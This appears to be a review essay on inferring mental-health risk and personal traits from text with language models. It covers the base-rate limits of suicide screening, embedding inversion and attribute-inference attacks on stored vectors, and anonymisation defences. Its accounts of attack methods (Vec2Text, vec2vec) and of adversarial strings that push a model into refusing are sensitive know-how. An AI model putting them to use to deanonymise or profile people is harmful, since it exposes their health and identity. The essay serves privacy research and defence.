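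A more recent competition used labels that are even less closely tied to a person's present danger. *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) describes its four categories for Reddit posts: no explicit mention of suicide, suicidal thoughts without a plan, a plan or self-harm, and a past attempt. A post about surviving an attempt ten years ago belongs in the fourth category, while a post about a plan for tonight belongs in the third. The task tests reading comprehension, and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 500 labelled posts placed second in a field of 13 teams.

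### Forum names as labels

Reddit has separate forums for many psychiatric conditions, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of labelled posts without asking anyone to rate them. *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication Using Large Language Model Embeddings* (Shewcraft, Schwarz and Micsinai Balan, 2025) used 37,195 posts from forums about schizophrenia, borderline personality disorder, depression, ADHD, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and bipolar disorder. The researchers, who work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, embedded the posts with GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter encoder, and trained a classifier to predict which forum each post came from.

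The classifier chose the correct forum for 73% of posts. Always choosing "depression", the largest forum, would be correct for 31%. The classifier's AUC of 0.95 does not mean near-perfect diagnosis, because with seven forums a model can rank posts well for each forum separately and still often choose the wrong one. For example, an older, smaller encoder had an AUC of 0.86 in the same test but chose the correct forum for only 54% of posts. ADHD was the easiest to recognise, with an F1 of 0.86, while borderline and bipolar disorder were near 0.6. The classifier often mistook posts about other conditions for posts about depression.

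Author leakage is not much of a problem here, because 97% of the posts came from different people. The labels are a bigger problem, because nobody checked whether the writers had the condition, and some may have been relatives or people who only suspected they had it. The classifier may also be distinguishing topics rather than conditions. Shewcraft and colleagues acknowledge that people in a trauma forum write about traumatic events and people in an ADHD forum write about difficulty learning. They reply that themes can be diagnostic too, since paranoia is a symptom of schizophrenia. That is a fair point about symptoms, but it doesn't apply to a post asking how to get an appointment or what a treatment feels like.

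The researchers tried to remove the most obvious clue by deleting every post that named the condition its forum was about, but this may have introduced another clue. If no post from the depression forum contains "depress" but posts from the anxiety forum still do, the word becomes a reliable sign that a post did not come from the depression forum. The data also contain no healthy people, so the 0.95 doesn't show whether the method could find someone with a psychiatric condition among ordinary Reddit users.

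### Crisis conversations and chat models

In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues used conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose trained volunteers counsel people by text message. After each conversation, the counsellor recorded what it was about, such as grief, bullying, self-harm or suicide. The researchers tested several methods on 13 such issues, and half the conversations in each test were about the issue.

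One method uses embeddings without training. It splits a conversation into clauses, embeds each one, and compares it with the embeddings of phrases that clinicians consider highly typical of a given issue. The score is the similarity of the closest match. The AUC averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 across issues. LIWC word counts also reached 0.82, but only after training on 4,000 conversations, and a specialised list of suicide-risk words reached 0.86 with the same training.

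Low and colleagues also tested whether each model recognised the clinicians' typical phrases in isolation. The LIWC model missed 23% of them. A version of the embedding method that compared clauses with only one typical phrase per issue missed 49%, although its AUC was also 0.82. A model can therefore have a good AUC and still miss plain statements of distress, which is worrying in a screening tool.

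The researchers could not send private crisis conversations to commercial chat models, so they tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Reddit posts from 2025, written after the models' training ended. Without any labelled examples, both had an average AUC of 0.91 at identifying which of 11 forums a post came from. The specialised word list reached 0.93 after training on 4,000 posts. Newer chat models have replaced both and may well do better, but the label is again the forum's name, so a higher score would still not show whether the writer was ill.

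Low and colleagues' second study comes closer to a real decision, because it tried to predict which conversations would end with a call to the emergency services. Of the 2,358 conversations in the test set, 206 (9%) did. A predictor used the similarity between each person's text and phrases for 49 known risk factors. It worked about as well on the first three quarters of a conversation as on the whole, so such a model could alert a supervisor sooner. One of its most useful signals was how much the person wrote compared with the counsellor.

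Here too the outcome is a human judgement, because a supervisor decided whether to call. The comparison was also easier than a supervisor's real task, because everyone in the other group had thoughts of suicide but no plan, means or time frame, which left out the difficult cases in between.

### Diagnoses and questionnaires

Medical records give a firmer label. Eichstaedt and colleagues predicted recorded diagnoses of depression from emergency patients' earlier Facebook posts with an AUC of 0.69, which they report is roughly as accurate as screening questionnaires judged against the same kind of records. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites an AUC of 0.72 for the same sample and takes 0.70 as the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination, so the result is borderline.

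The sample has about one depressed patient in six. Eichstaedt explains in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses* that an algorithm declaring nobody depressed would be about 85% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure here. An AUC is better, but it doesn't show how many people a screening programme would find. If the model's scores for depressed and other patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the share of cases it catches while wrongly flagging 10% of the others is

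Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At an AUC of 0.69, the share is 28%. In this sample that means 32 of the 114 depressed patients, along with 57 of the 569 others. Catching 80% of the depressed patients would mean wrongly flagging about 56% of the rest.

Other studies with medical records had similar results. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019) analysed about 20 million words from 999 consenting patients. Facebook language predicted 18 of 21 disease categories better than demographics did, and worked particularly well for diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020) compared healthy volunteers with people who had clinically confirmed schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders.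 Its algorithms could use Facebook activity to distinguish the groups more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalisation. The paper suggests using such data alongside a clinician's assessment, much like an X-ray, and not as a diagnosis.

*Deep Neural Networks Detect Suicide Risk from Textual Facebook Posts* reports that five decades of research on predicting suicide had produced AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58. The paper's models used contextual embeddings of 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users. The label came from clinically valid information about the users rather than readers' opinions of the posts. One model predicted suicide risk directly, while another first predicted personality, psychosocial problems and psychiatric disorders.

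Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text*, trained a neural network on short character sequences from Twitter users' posts to predict suicide attempts and several psychiatric conditions together. It reached an AUC of 0.848 for attempts, much better than 0.58. By the formula above, a model with that AUC would catch about 57% of cases at 10% false alarms. However, they identified the 1,208 people who had attempted suicide from their own public statements, and used each person's entire Twitter history. Many of the posts may date from after the attempt, so the model could be recognising people who write about having survived one. They also say that their matched sample does not represent the population and that nobody should use the results to assess social media users in general.

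Depression questionnaire scores are harder to predict from text than the forum a post came from. In *Head versus heart*, predictions from BERT embeddings of Facebook posts had a correlation of 0.20 with loneliness, compared with 0.13 for predictions from age and gender. For depression, adding BERT to age and gender raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.32 and cut the average error from 4.63 to 4.52 points. Most of what such a model can predict about a person's depression score can therefore be predicted from age and gender alone. School essays seem to reveal somewhat more. Ganesan and colleagues used them to predict teachers' ratings of 11-year-olds' adjustment, with an adjusted correlation of 0.51, or about 0.38 before the adjustment.

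### False alarms in a population of one million

People at risk make up a far larger share of these studies' samples than of the general population. Suppose a platform screens one million users, 1% of whom are at risk, using a model with the same error rates as the depression test in the earlier example. The model correctly flags 80% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. That is 8,000 of the 10,000 people at risk and 99,000 others, so only 7.5% of the 107,000 flagged people are at risk.

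The table repeats the calculation for other base rates:

| People with the outcome, per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87,000 (as in the crisis-line test set) | 69,600 | 91,300 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 90 (deaths by suicide in a year) | 72 | 99,991 | 0.07% |

The last row uses the World Health Organization's figure, cited by Pokrywka and colleagues, of more than 720,000 deaths by suicide a year, or roughly 90 per million people worldwide. The first row shows why a model can be useful to a crisis line, where everybody has already asked for help, but nearly useless on the general public.

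The example also assumes a more accurate model than any above that uses people's diagnoses or attempts as the label, since catching 80% of cases with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of 0.93. With Benton and colleagues' AUC of 0.848, 5.4% of the people flagged in the second row would be at risk. With the AUC of 0.69 for depression in medical records, 2.8% would be, or about one in 36.

Low and colleagues note that low precision is common in suicide risk assessment. A better encoder helps only if it greatly reduces false alarms. For half of the flagged people in the second row to be true cases, the model would have to flag fewer than 1% of the people who are not at risk while still catching 80% of those who are.

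### Which responses can justify false alarms

How much a low share of true cases matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. HAI's *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction* (2021), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, argues that high rates of underdiagnosis and undertreatment call for new screening methods. Ganesan and colleagues cite estimates that only 13% to 49% of people with conditions such as depression receive even minimally adequate treatment. Zirikly and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed cases. If a flagged person merely sees a friendly message with a helpline number, 99,000 unnecessary messages may be a small drawback compared with reaching 8,000 people in danger.

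Low and colleagues suggest weighing this with a net benefit analysis, a method from medical statistics:

net benefit = (true cases flagged − w × false alarms) / people screened

Here w is the harm of one unnecessary response divided by the benefit of reaching one person at risk. In the example with 1% at risk, the net benefit is positive only if w is below 8,000/99,000, or about 1/12. With 0.1% at risk, w has to be below about 1/125. For a kind message, w could plausibly be below both limits. For a police visit to someone's home, it might be above even 1/12, and Low and colleagues point out that the harms of emergency interventions may differ between populations.

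The less effort a response takes, though, the weaker the case for using a model. A platform could show a helpline number to every user, which would miss nobody and require no inference about anyone's health. The best argument for selecting users is that people ignore a message they see every day, so showing it to fewer people may make it more effective, but none of the accuracy results above test this. A message shown because of a prediction also reveals the prediction, and Ganesan and colleagues say that predictions should not reach people without expert involvement. Zirikly and colleagues warn that the label can stigmatise people even when it is correct.

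Staffing quickly limits any more substantial help. If a clinician spent half an hour on each of the 107,000 flagged people, this would take 53,500 hours, or about a year for 30 clinicians, and about 28 of them would spend that year on people who were not at risk. Zirikly and colleagues expect flagged users to far exceed clinical capacity, so they asked for four levels of risk instead of two to let services put the most urgent cases first. On their data, though, systems often confused moderate with severe risk, so the order of priority is also unreliable.

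A second check could reduce the number of people flagged. If everyone flagged then took a questionnaire with the same error rates as the model, and its errors were independent of the model's, 16,300 people would still be flagged, of whom 6,400 (39%) would be at risk. But the two steps together would catch only 64% of the people at risk.

### Race and platform

Accuracy for one group may not carry over to another. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 Americans who shared their Facebook posts and completed a standard depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half White, matched on age and gender. The researchers trained models on one group's posts, tested them on both groups, and measured accuracy as the correlation between the models' predictions and questionnaire scores.

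| Training group and method | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White, words and topics | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black, words and topics | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White, BERT embeddings | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black, BERT embeddings | 0.16 | 0.06 |

By the median formula, a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to placing 63% of people on the correct side of the median, and a correlation of 0.13 to placing 54%. With 434 people in each group, this difference is too large to be due to chance.

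Training on data from the group with less accurate predictions, the usual remedy for such a gap, did not work here. Models trained on Black participants' posts were no better for Black participants, and they did better on White participants than on Black participants. More data might still help, since 434 people is a small training set, but models trained on the same number of White participants did well.

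Part of the reason is that familiar signs of depression were missing among Black participants. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often and wrote more about worthlessness and not belonging, but these measures did not vary with depression among Black participants. Black participants also used "I" more overall, so a model that treats the word as a sign of depression would tend to overestimate their depression as well as rank them badly. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone or speed of speech. The questionnaire could also work differently for the two groups, which would lower the correlation even if the language did reflect depression.

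In 2021, Ganesan and colleagues did not expect marginalised groups to be more likely to face errors, because these groups are well represented on social media and most labels came from the users themselves. Rai and colleagues' study used equal numbers and self-report labels and still found a large gap. This result supports Ganesan and colleagues' call to test for such disparities before any deployment.

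The evidence on whether models transfer between platforms is less clear. Liu and colleagues applied models trained on Facebook posts to their 120 volunteers' text messages. The correlation with depression scores fell slightly for word-based models and from 0.25 to 0.08 for RoBERTa embeddings. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the models generalise. But a sample of 120 people is too small to reliably detect a drop of this size. A measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from −0.10 to 0.26, so the embedding model may have kept all its accuracy or lost all of it.

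Their other results are mixed. Embedding-based estimates of life satisfaction and stress were about as accurate from text messages as from Facebook. The researchers also trained new models on the 120 people's own writing. For depression, a model trained on text messages reached 0.32 when tested on Facebook posts but only 0.09 when tested on text messages. This suggests that people's messages reveal less about depression than their posts do. The messages also contained fewer words, with a median of 3,607 per person against 12,800 on Facebook. People mostly used them to make plans and reply to one another. Contractions such as "I'll" strongly influenced the depression estimates, which probably reflects writing style rather than mood.

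### Missed cases

A model that catches 80% of cases still misses 2,000 of the 10,000 people at risk in the example. They are hard to find among the 893,000 people the model did not flag, of whom about one in 450 is at risk. A service may take the absence of a flag as reassurance and look less closely at someone who needs help.

The people most likely to die by suicide may be the least represented in the data used to build these models. About 79% of Crisis Text Line's users are female and 76% are under 25, and 76% of the participants in Rai and colleagues' study were women. Most people who die by suicide are men, and none of these studies reports how well its model works for older men. Events can also change the language people use. Low and colleagues left out conversations from 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had changed what people wrote about. That is reasonable for research, but a working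 system would have had to handle those years.

The strongest argument for trying text is that existing methods also miss many people. Zirikly and colleagues cite a review of 70 studies, which found that 80% of people who were not in psychiatric treatment and later died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts when a general practitioner asked. A follow-up questionnaire would therefore miss many of the people that a language model had correctly flagged. Social media posts also cover the long gaps between medical appointments, when a clinician has no information.

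Task C tested this use with only people's ordinary posts. The best official entry had an average F1 of 0.27 over the low, moderate and severe levels. Its F1 for severe risk alone was 0.53, compared with about 0.35 for labelling everyone severe. Ordinary posts therefore carry some sign of severe risk, even when people write about other things. But half of the people in the test had posted in SuicideWatch at some point, and in a real screening programme almost nobody would have.

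## What stored embeddings reveal to someone who obtains them

A model that predicts traits from embeddings doesn't need the original messages. Someone who obtains only the embeddings can therefore estimate the writer's traits as accurately as a researcher who has the text and uses the same encoder. They can sometimes reconstruct the text too.

### Where embeddings are kept

Search engines store an embedding of each document to match documents to queries by meaning. Recommendation systems store embeddings of items and users for a similar purpose. Many chatbots keep embeddings of a company's files in a vector database, such as Pinecone, Weaviate or Chroma, and look up the passages closest to each question before answering. Companies often rent these databases and may also pay an outside service, such as OpenAI's or Mistral's, to compute the embeddings. That service sees the text, but the database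 host may receive only numbers (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*).

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that an organisation that deletes text but keeps its embeddings, to hold less personal data, may still hold recoverable text. Firms have tended to treat embeddings as safer than text, and the paper describes a common assumption that an embedding keeps a text's meaning but loses its wording.

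An embedding of 768 numbers has plenty of room for a short text, even though nobody can read the text by looking at the numbers. If an encoder has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15 bits of information, so 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) need at most 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits. The encoder therefore doesn't have to discard the wording, and how much it keeps depends on its training.

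Three kinds of attack exploit what remains:

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker does | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Embeddings, and labelled examples from the same encoder | Trains a predictor | Estimates of the writer's traits |
| Author re-identification | Embeddings, and sentences by each of several possible authors | Trains a classifier to tell those authors apart | A likely name from the list |
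| Embedding inversion | Embeddings, and usually access to the encoder | Trains a model to write text with a matching embedding | The text, or its gist |

A chatbot that answers from documents uses their text as well as their embeddings, so a thief who copies all of its data may not need these methods. The methods matter most when embeddings are stored without the text, for example by a hosting company, in a shared data set, or in a backup kept after the original messages are deleted.

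### Predicting traits without the text

Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022), in *You Are What You Write*, tested what embeddings of Trustpilot reviews of online shops reveal about the reviewers. They trained classifiers on about 136,000 English reviews, using embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and other models. With RoBERTa, the classifier was right about the reviewer's gender for 80% of reviews, and about age band and country for 81% each. Their weakest classifier was right 54% of the time for gender, 60% for age band and 76% for country, which matches the accuracy of always naming the largest group. The embeddings therefore revealed a good deal about gender and age but little about country. For French reviews, even the age predictions were about as accurate as always naming the largest group.

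An accuracy of 80% from a single review is surprisingly high, given that predictions from single Reddit comments were only slightly better than random guessing. Author leakage may partly explain this. Plant and colleagues chose the test reviews by text similarity, not by author, so the same reviewer could appear in both the training and test data.

An attacker would rarely have 136,000 labelled examples, but labelled data from a few hundred people can be enough. Anyone who knows which encoder was used can run it on public posts by people who state their age, so those people don't have to be in the stolen data.

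An attacker can infer personal traits more accurately if the stolen records show which embeddings belong to the same person. The attacker can then average those embeddings into a user embedding and reach roughly the accuracy that researchers get with hundreds of posts per person. Without that link, each embedding represents one short text by an unknown writer, and estimates of age or gender will usually be poor.

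Facts stated in a text are easier to recover from its embedding than traits the text only implies. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) recovered nationalities, birthdays and criminal charges without labelled examples by embedding each possible answer and choosing the one closest to the text's embedding. They report high accuracy on encyclopedia, news, medical and legal texts, but their method identifies what a document is about, which is a different task from inferring its author's personality.

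### Recognising the author

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) showed early on that embeddings can be used to identify who wrote a text. They embedded sentences from books by 100 to 800 authors and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. They then tested it on other sentences, counting an answer as correct if the true author was among its top five guesses. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors and 0.6% with 800. With the best encoders, the classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of identifying authors by style.

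Those encoders learned to give neighbouring sentences similar embeddings. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, so as a side effect this training rewards an encoder for picking up an author's habits. Document-tuned encoders learn in a similar way, so their embeddings probably contain information about authors too. But the sentences came from books, and an author's sentences may share characters and settings. Some of the accuracy could come from recognising a story, which would help less with a stranger's emails.

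The attack also needs a list of candidates that includes the true author. It works best when suspicion already falls on a small group, such as 100 employees, one of whom wrote an anonymous complaint. Searching a whole platform is much harder. If a matching method wrongly accepts one person in 10,000, a search of a million accounts produces about 100 wrong matches and at most one correct one.

The term "re-identification" can mislead here. The 2025 version of Plant and colleagues' study has "author re-identification" in its subtitle, but its classifiers predict gender, age band and country and do not match anyone to a name. An attacker who wants a name may do better to reconstruct the text from its embedding and look for a name there.

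### Reconstructing the text

Song and Raghunathan also recovered the words of a sentence from its embedding, though not their order, with an F1 of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Three years later, Morris and colleagues recovered whole texts with the words in order.

Vec2Text reconstructs text from its embedding by repeated correction. One model writes a first guess from the embedding. The encoder then embeds the guess, and a second model revises it using the difference between the two embeddings. In one example, the first guess at a Wikipedia sentence about a German painter had the right name but the wrong birth date and town. The fourth guess matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds, a version with feedback from the encoder recovered 52% of texts exactly, compared with 4% for a version without it.

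Searching over several possible corrections at each round raised the figure to 92% for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder. With an OpenAI encoder and web text of the same length, the method recovered 61%.

Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens and chosen because each contained a patient's name. The names were fake because the hospital data had no real ones. The method recovered the full name in 89% of notes but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. An attacker can therefore learn whom a record concerns even when the rest of the text contains errors.

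*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, a 2025 reproduction study, reported a BLEU score of 0.49 on Wikipedia text after one round of correction, compared with 0.51 in the original study. BLEU measures the overlap of word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes tested the same method on newer commercial encoders. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

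| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The first row is worrying because the health prompts are the kind of question people type into a chatbot. They may be easier to reconstruct than other text, because many people phrase such questions in the same way, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well their models could guess without an embedding. But a blind guess would rarely match a particular question of 60 to 80 characters word for word, so the embedding must supply most of the information. The prompts are not patient records, and the researchers did not measure how often the method recovers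 a name or a diagnosis.

A more thorough attack could exceed these percentages. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction and no search, whereas the 92% in the 2023 study took 50 rounds with a search. Elaasar and Lopes's attack took about 60 hours of training on five graphics processors for each commercial encoder, but an attacker needs to train the model only once per encoder and can then use it on any number of that encoder's embeddings.

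### When the attacker does not know the encoder

Different encoders turn the same text into unrelated lists of numbers, so Vec2Text must train on output from the encoder that produced the stored embeddings. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) compare several newer methods and conclude that each needs either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

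Keeping the encoder's name secret gives limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider can often identify it by checking which known encoder would return the same documents as the search system. The method requires a public document collection and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that trains a network to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a familiar one, without needing any text known to appear in both sets. It relies on the fact that texts that lie close together for one encoder tend to lie close together for another. Training penalised the network if a second network could tell its translations from genuine embeddings, if translating an embedding to the other encoder and back changed it, or if the distances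 between texts changed.

On text similar to the training data, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records, the rate was 1% to 60% for encoders built on different base models.

Jha and colleagues then applied an existing inversion method to translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that 40 of the 50 reconstructions (80%) revealed some information from the original. With so few emails, the true rate for that pair could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Revealing "some information" is also an easy standard to meet. The method recovers the subject of a message, and sometimes a person's or company's name, but not the message itself. For example, an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval came back as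 a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement.

They also tried to identify diseases from embeddings of medical records, counting a result as correct if any of the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions applied to the patient. This worked for 76% to 100% of records with a known encoder, and for 9% to 36% with an unknown encoder built on a different base model. They did not test age, gender or personality. A predictor trained on the known encoder might work on translated embeddings, but translation loses detail, and the cues to personality are already weak.

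### What limits these attacks

Text length is the main obstacle to reconstruction. In Morris and colleagues' tests with the OpenAI encoder, the share of texts recovered exactly fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at about 81 tokens. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, the BLEU score was only 0.15, though about half of the individual words were correct. Search queries, chat messages and short notes are therefore much more exposed to reconstruction than long documents. Trait prediction, by contrast, usually improves with more writing from the same person.

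**Added noise** stops attackers who don't account for it. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2%, and the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its former value. But an attacker can train a model to handle the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, first trained a network to remove noise of this size and then reconstructed the text. On short texts, the BLEU score was 0.49, compared with 0.19 for a model trained directly on noisy embeddings and 0.63 without noise. On longer news items, it was only 0.08, but the score without noise was 0.10, so length was the main obstacle there too.

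Noise may also hide a single message better than it hides the writer's traits. Noise of this size moves a 768-number embedding of length 1 by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. If the noise is independent for each message, averaging 100 messages by one person cuts this to 0.028 but keeps the features the messages share. Noise that garbles each message could therefore leave an estimate of the writer's age almost unchanged.

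A lack of labelled examples limits the prediction of some traits more than others. Many people state their age or gender online, so those labels are easy to collect. Personality scores and depression diagnoses come from volunteers and hospitals, and few attackers have such data. The name of the forum where someone posts is easy to get but a poor substitute.

All these attacks require the attacker to steal the embeddings, intercept them, or be the company that stores them. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder also needs a lot of embeddings. With a million, vec2vec found the correct match for 92% of texts, compared with 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. A small firm's database might not be large enough for this method, but it would still be exposed to attacks that use the encoder itself.

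### The embeddings inside a chat model

As a chat model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, as an encoder's layers do. These numbers, called activations, are in effect an embedding of everything the user has written so far. Users never see them, but the company running the model can record them, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. Some proposed systems run part of a model on the user's device and send only its activations to a server, in the hope that this is more private than sending the text.

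In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are predictors trained on a model's activations, to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat version of Llama 2. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displayed the estimates beside the conversation and let the user change them. Changing an estimate altered the activations and the model's answers, which suggests that the model uses such information to produce its answers.

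Chat models generated the training conversations by playing users of a given age or background, and these invented users are probably more typical of their group than real people are. Neplenbroek and colleagues found much weaker results on single conversations from real people.

A single ordinary conversation may contain too little information for any method to infer the user's traits. Chat services that use earlier conversations give the model more information. With that much text, probes might do as well as the chat model that read the donated ChatGPT histories, but the probe studies described here did not test this.

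## How far technical defences prevent the inference

Defences can change the text before it is embedded, change the embedding, or restrict access to the data a company stores. A defence that defeats one attacker may barely hinder another, so how well it seems to work depends heavily on the attacker used in the test.

### Removing names and stated facts

The simplest defence is software that finds and masks names, dates, places and other identifiers. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives an example of a clue that such software misses. A Reddit user mentions walking past after final exams to see the "left shark thing" live. The comment names no place, but the left shark danced in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

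One study ran Microsoft's Azure Language Service, a commercial masking tool, on the comments of 426 Reddit users and had GPT-4 guess eight attributes, including age, sex and location. Masking lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86.7% to 66.3%. It also damaged the text, and human raters scored the readability of masked comments at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain paraphrasing removed much of the text's usefulness and hardly reduced GPT-4's accuracy. Zaman and Garimella found that filtered ChatGPT histories still reveal country and gender.

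### Rewriting against an attacker

Staab and colleagues' own method uses one language model as the attacker and another as the editor. The attacker guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues led to each guess. The editor then removes or generalises those clues, and the attacker tries again. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When the editor did not receive the attacker's guesses, accuracy after five rounds was about 10 percentage points higher.

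Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. The 50 raters scored the rewritten comments 0.89 for readability and 0.93 for whether they would post the new version in place of the original, compared with 0.37 for masking. Scores for preserving meaning were lower, at 0.79, 0.73 and 0.67 after one, two and three rounds.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, also give the editor a list of the words that most influence a language model's guess and a step-by-step account of the attacker's reasoning. The editor may generalise but not invent, so "my husband and I" can become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I". On real Reddit posts, GPT-4o guessed 79% of attributes correctly from the originals, 41% after the older rewriting method and 30% after the new one. Every percentage in that test is a multiple of one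 seventieth, so the test probably used 70 labels. If so, GPT-4o guessed 29 correctly after the older method and 21 after the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

People often reveal a trait on purpose. Someone who asks whether to retire at 60 needs readers to know their age. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, therefore have a model identify a message's purpose and then rewrite only the clues that are unnecessary for it. They compared three defences on the same kind of Reddit comments. The table gives the share of attributes that a chat model still guessed correctly.

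| Attribute | Original text | Azure masking | Rewriting against an attacker | Rewriting by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gender | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Income | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Education | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Relationship status | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Occupation | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Location | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
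| All attributes | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness of the text | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Location is easy to hide because the clues are a few specific words. Accuracy on gender and income barely changes, partly because an attacker choosing between two or three answers will often be right without any clue. The study does not report how often guessing the largest group would be correct. In Yan and colleagues' tests, however, rewriting lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy on gender from 79% to 53%, close to chance. Staab and colleagues also describe difficulty hiding gender. After their method had removed every statement of one writer's sex, GPT-4 still guessed "female" because the comment was about lipstick.

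The usefulness score in the last row is partly misleading. It includes measures of word overlap, which are higher for masking because it leaves most words unchanged, even though masked text scored only 0.37 for readability. Rewriting by purpose preserves more of the text but doesn't hide more. On a second, synthetic data set, the attacker inferred 41% of attributes correctly after rewriting by purpose and 33% after rewriting against an attacker.

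Yan and colleagues also tried to make the attacker's model refuse. They append a short string to the post and change it at random, up to 10,000 times, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On real posts, this cut the accuracy of three open models from 44–63% to 0–7%. The search needs the model's word probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI don't fully provide, so the team did not test it on GPT-4o. An attacker can also weaken the defence by removing odd-looking strings before making the inference. When GPT-4o did this to synthetic posts, accuracy rose from about 0–2% to 24% for one model and 34% for another. The string would do nothing against a predictor trained on embeddings, because such a predictor always outputs an estimate.

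All three teams measured success by what a chat model guessed. An attacker with labelled examples could rewrite them the same way and train a predictor on the resulting embeddings, but none of the teams tested this. The attacker would probably recover some information about a person with hundreds of posts, because small habits, such as men's heavier use of articles, persist when chat models rephrase a text.

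### Warnings and suggested rewordings

People are poor at noticing when they need such tools. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments, from each of which a language model could infer one of eight attributes. Participants did only slightly better than chance at telling which attributes were exposed.

The researchers then told each participant which attribute the comment exposed and asked them to rewrite it to hide that attribute. Even with this warning, only 28% of the rewrites succeeded. That was better than Rescriber, a tool that replaces stated personal details, but worse than ChatGPT given the same information. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. A real user would have to worry about eight attributes at once, rather than one.

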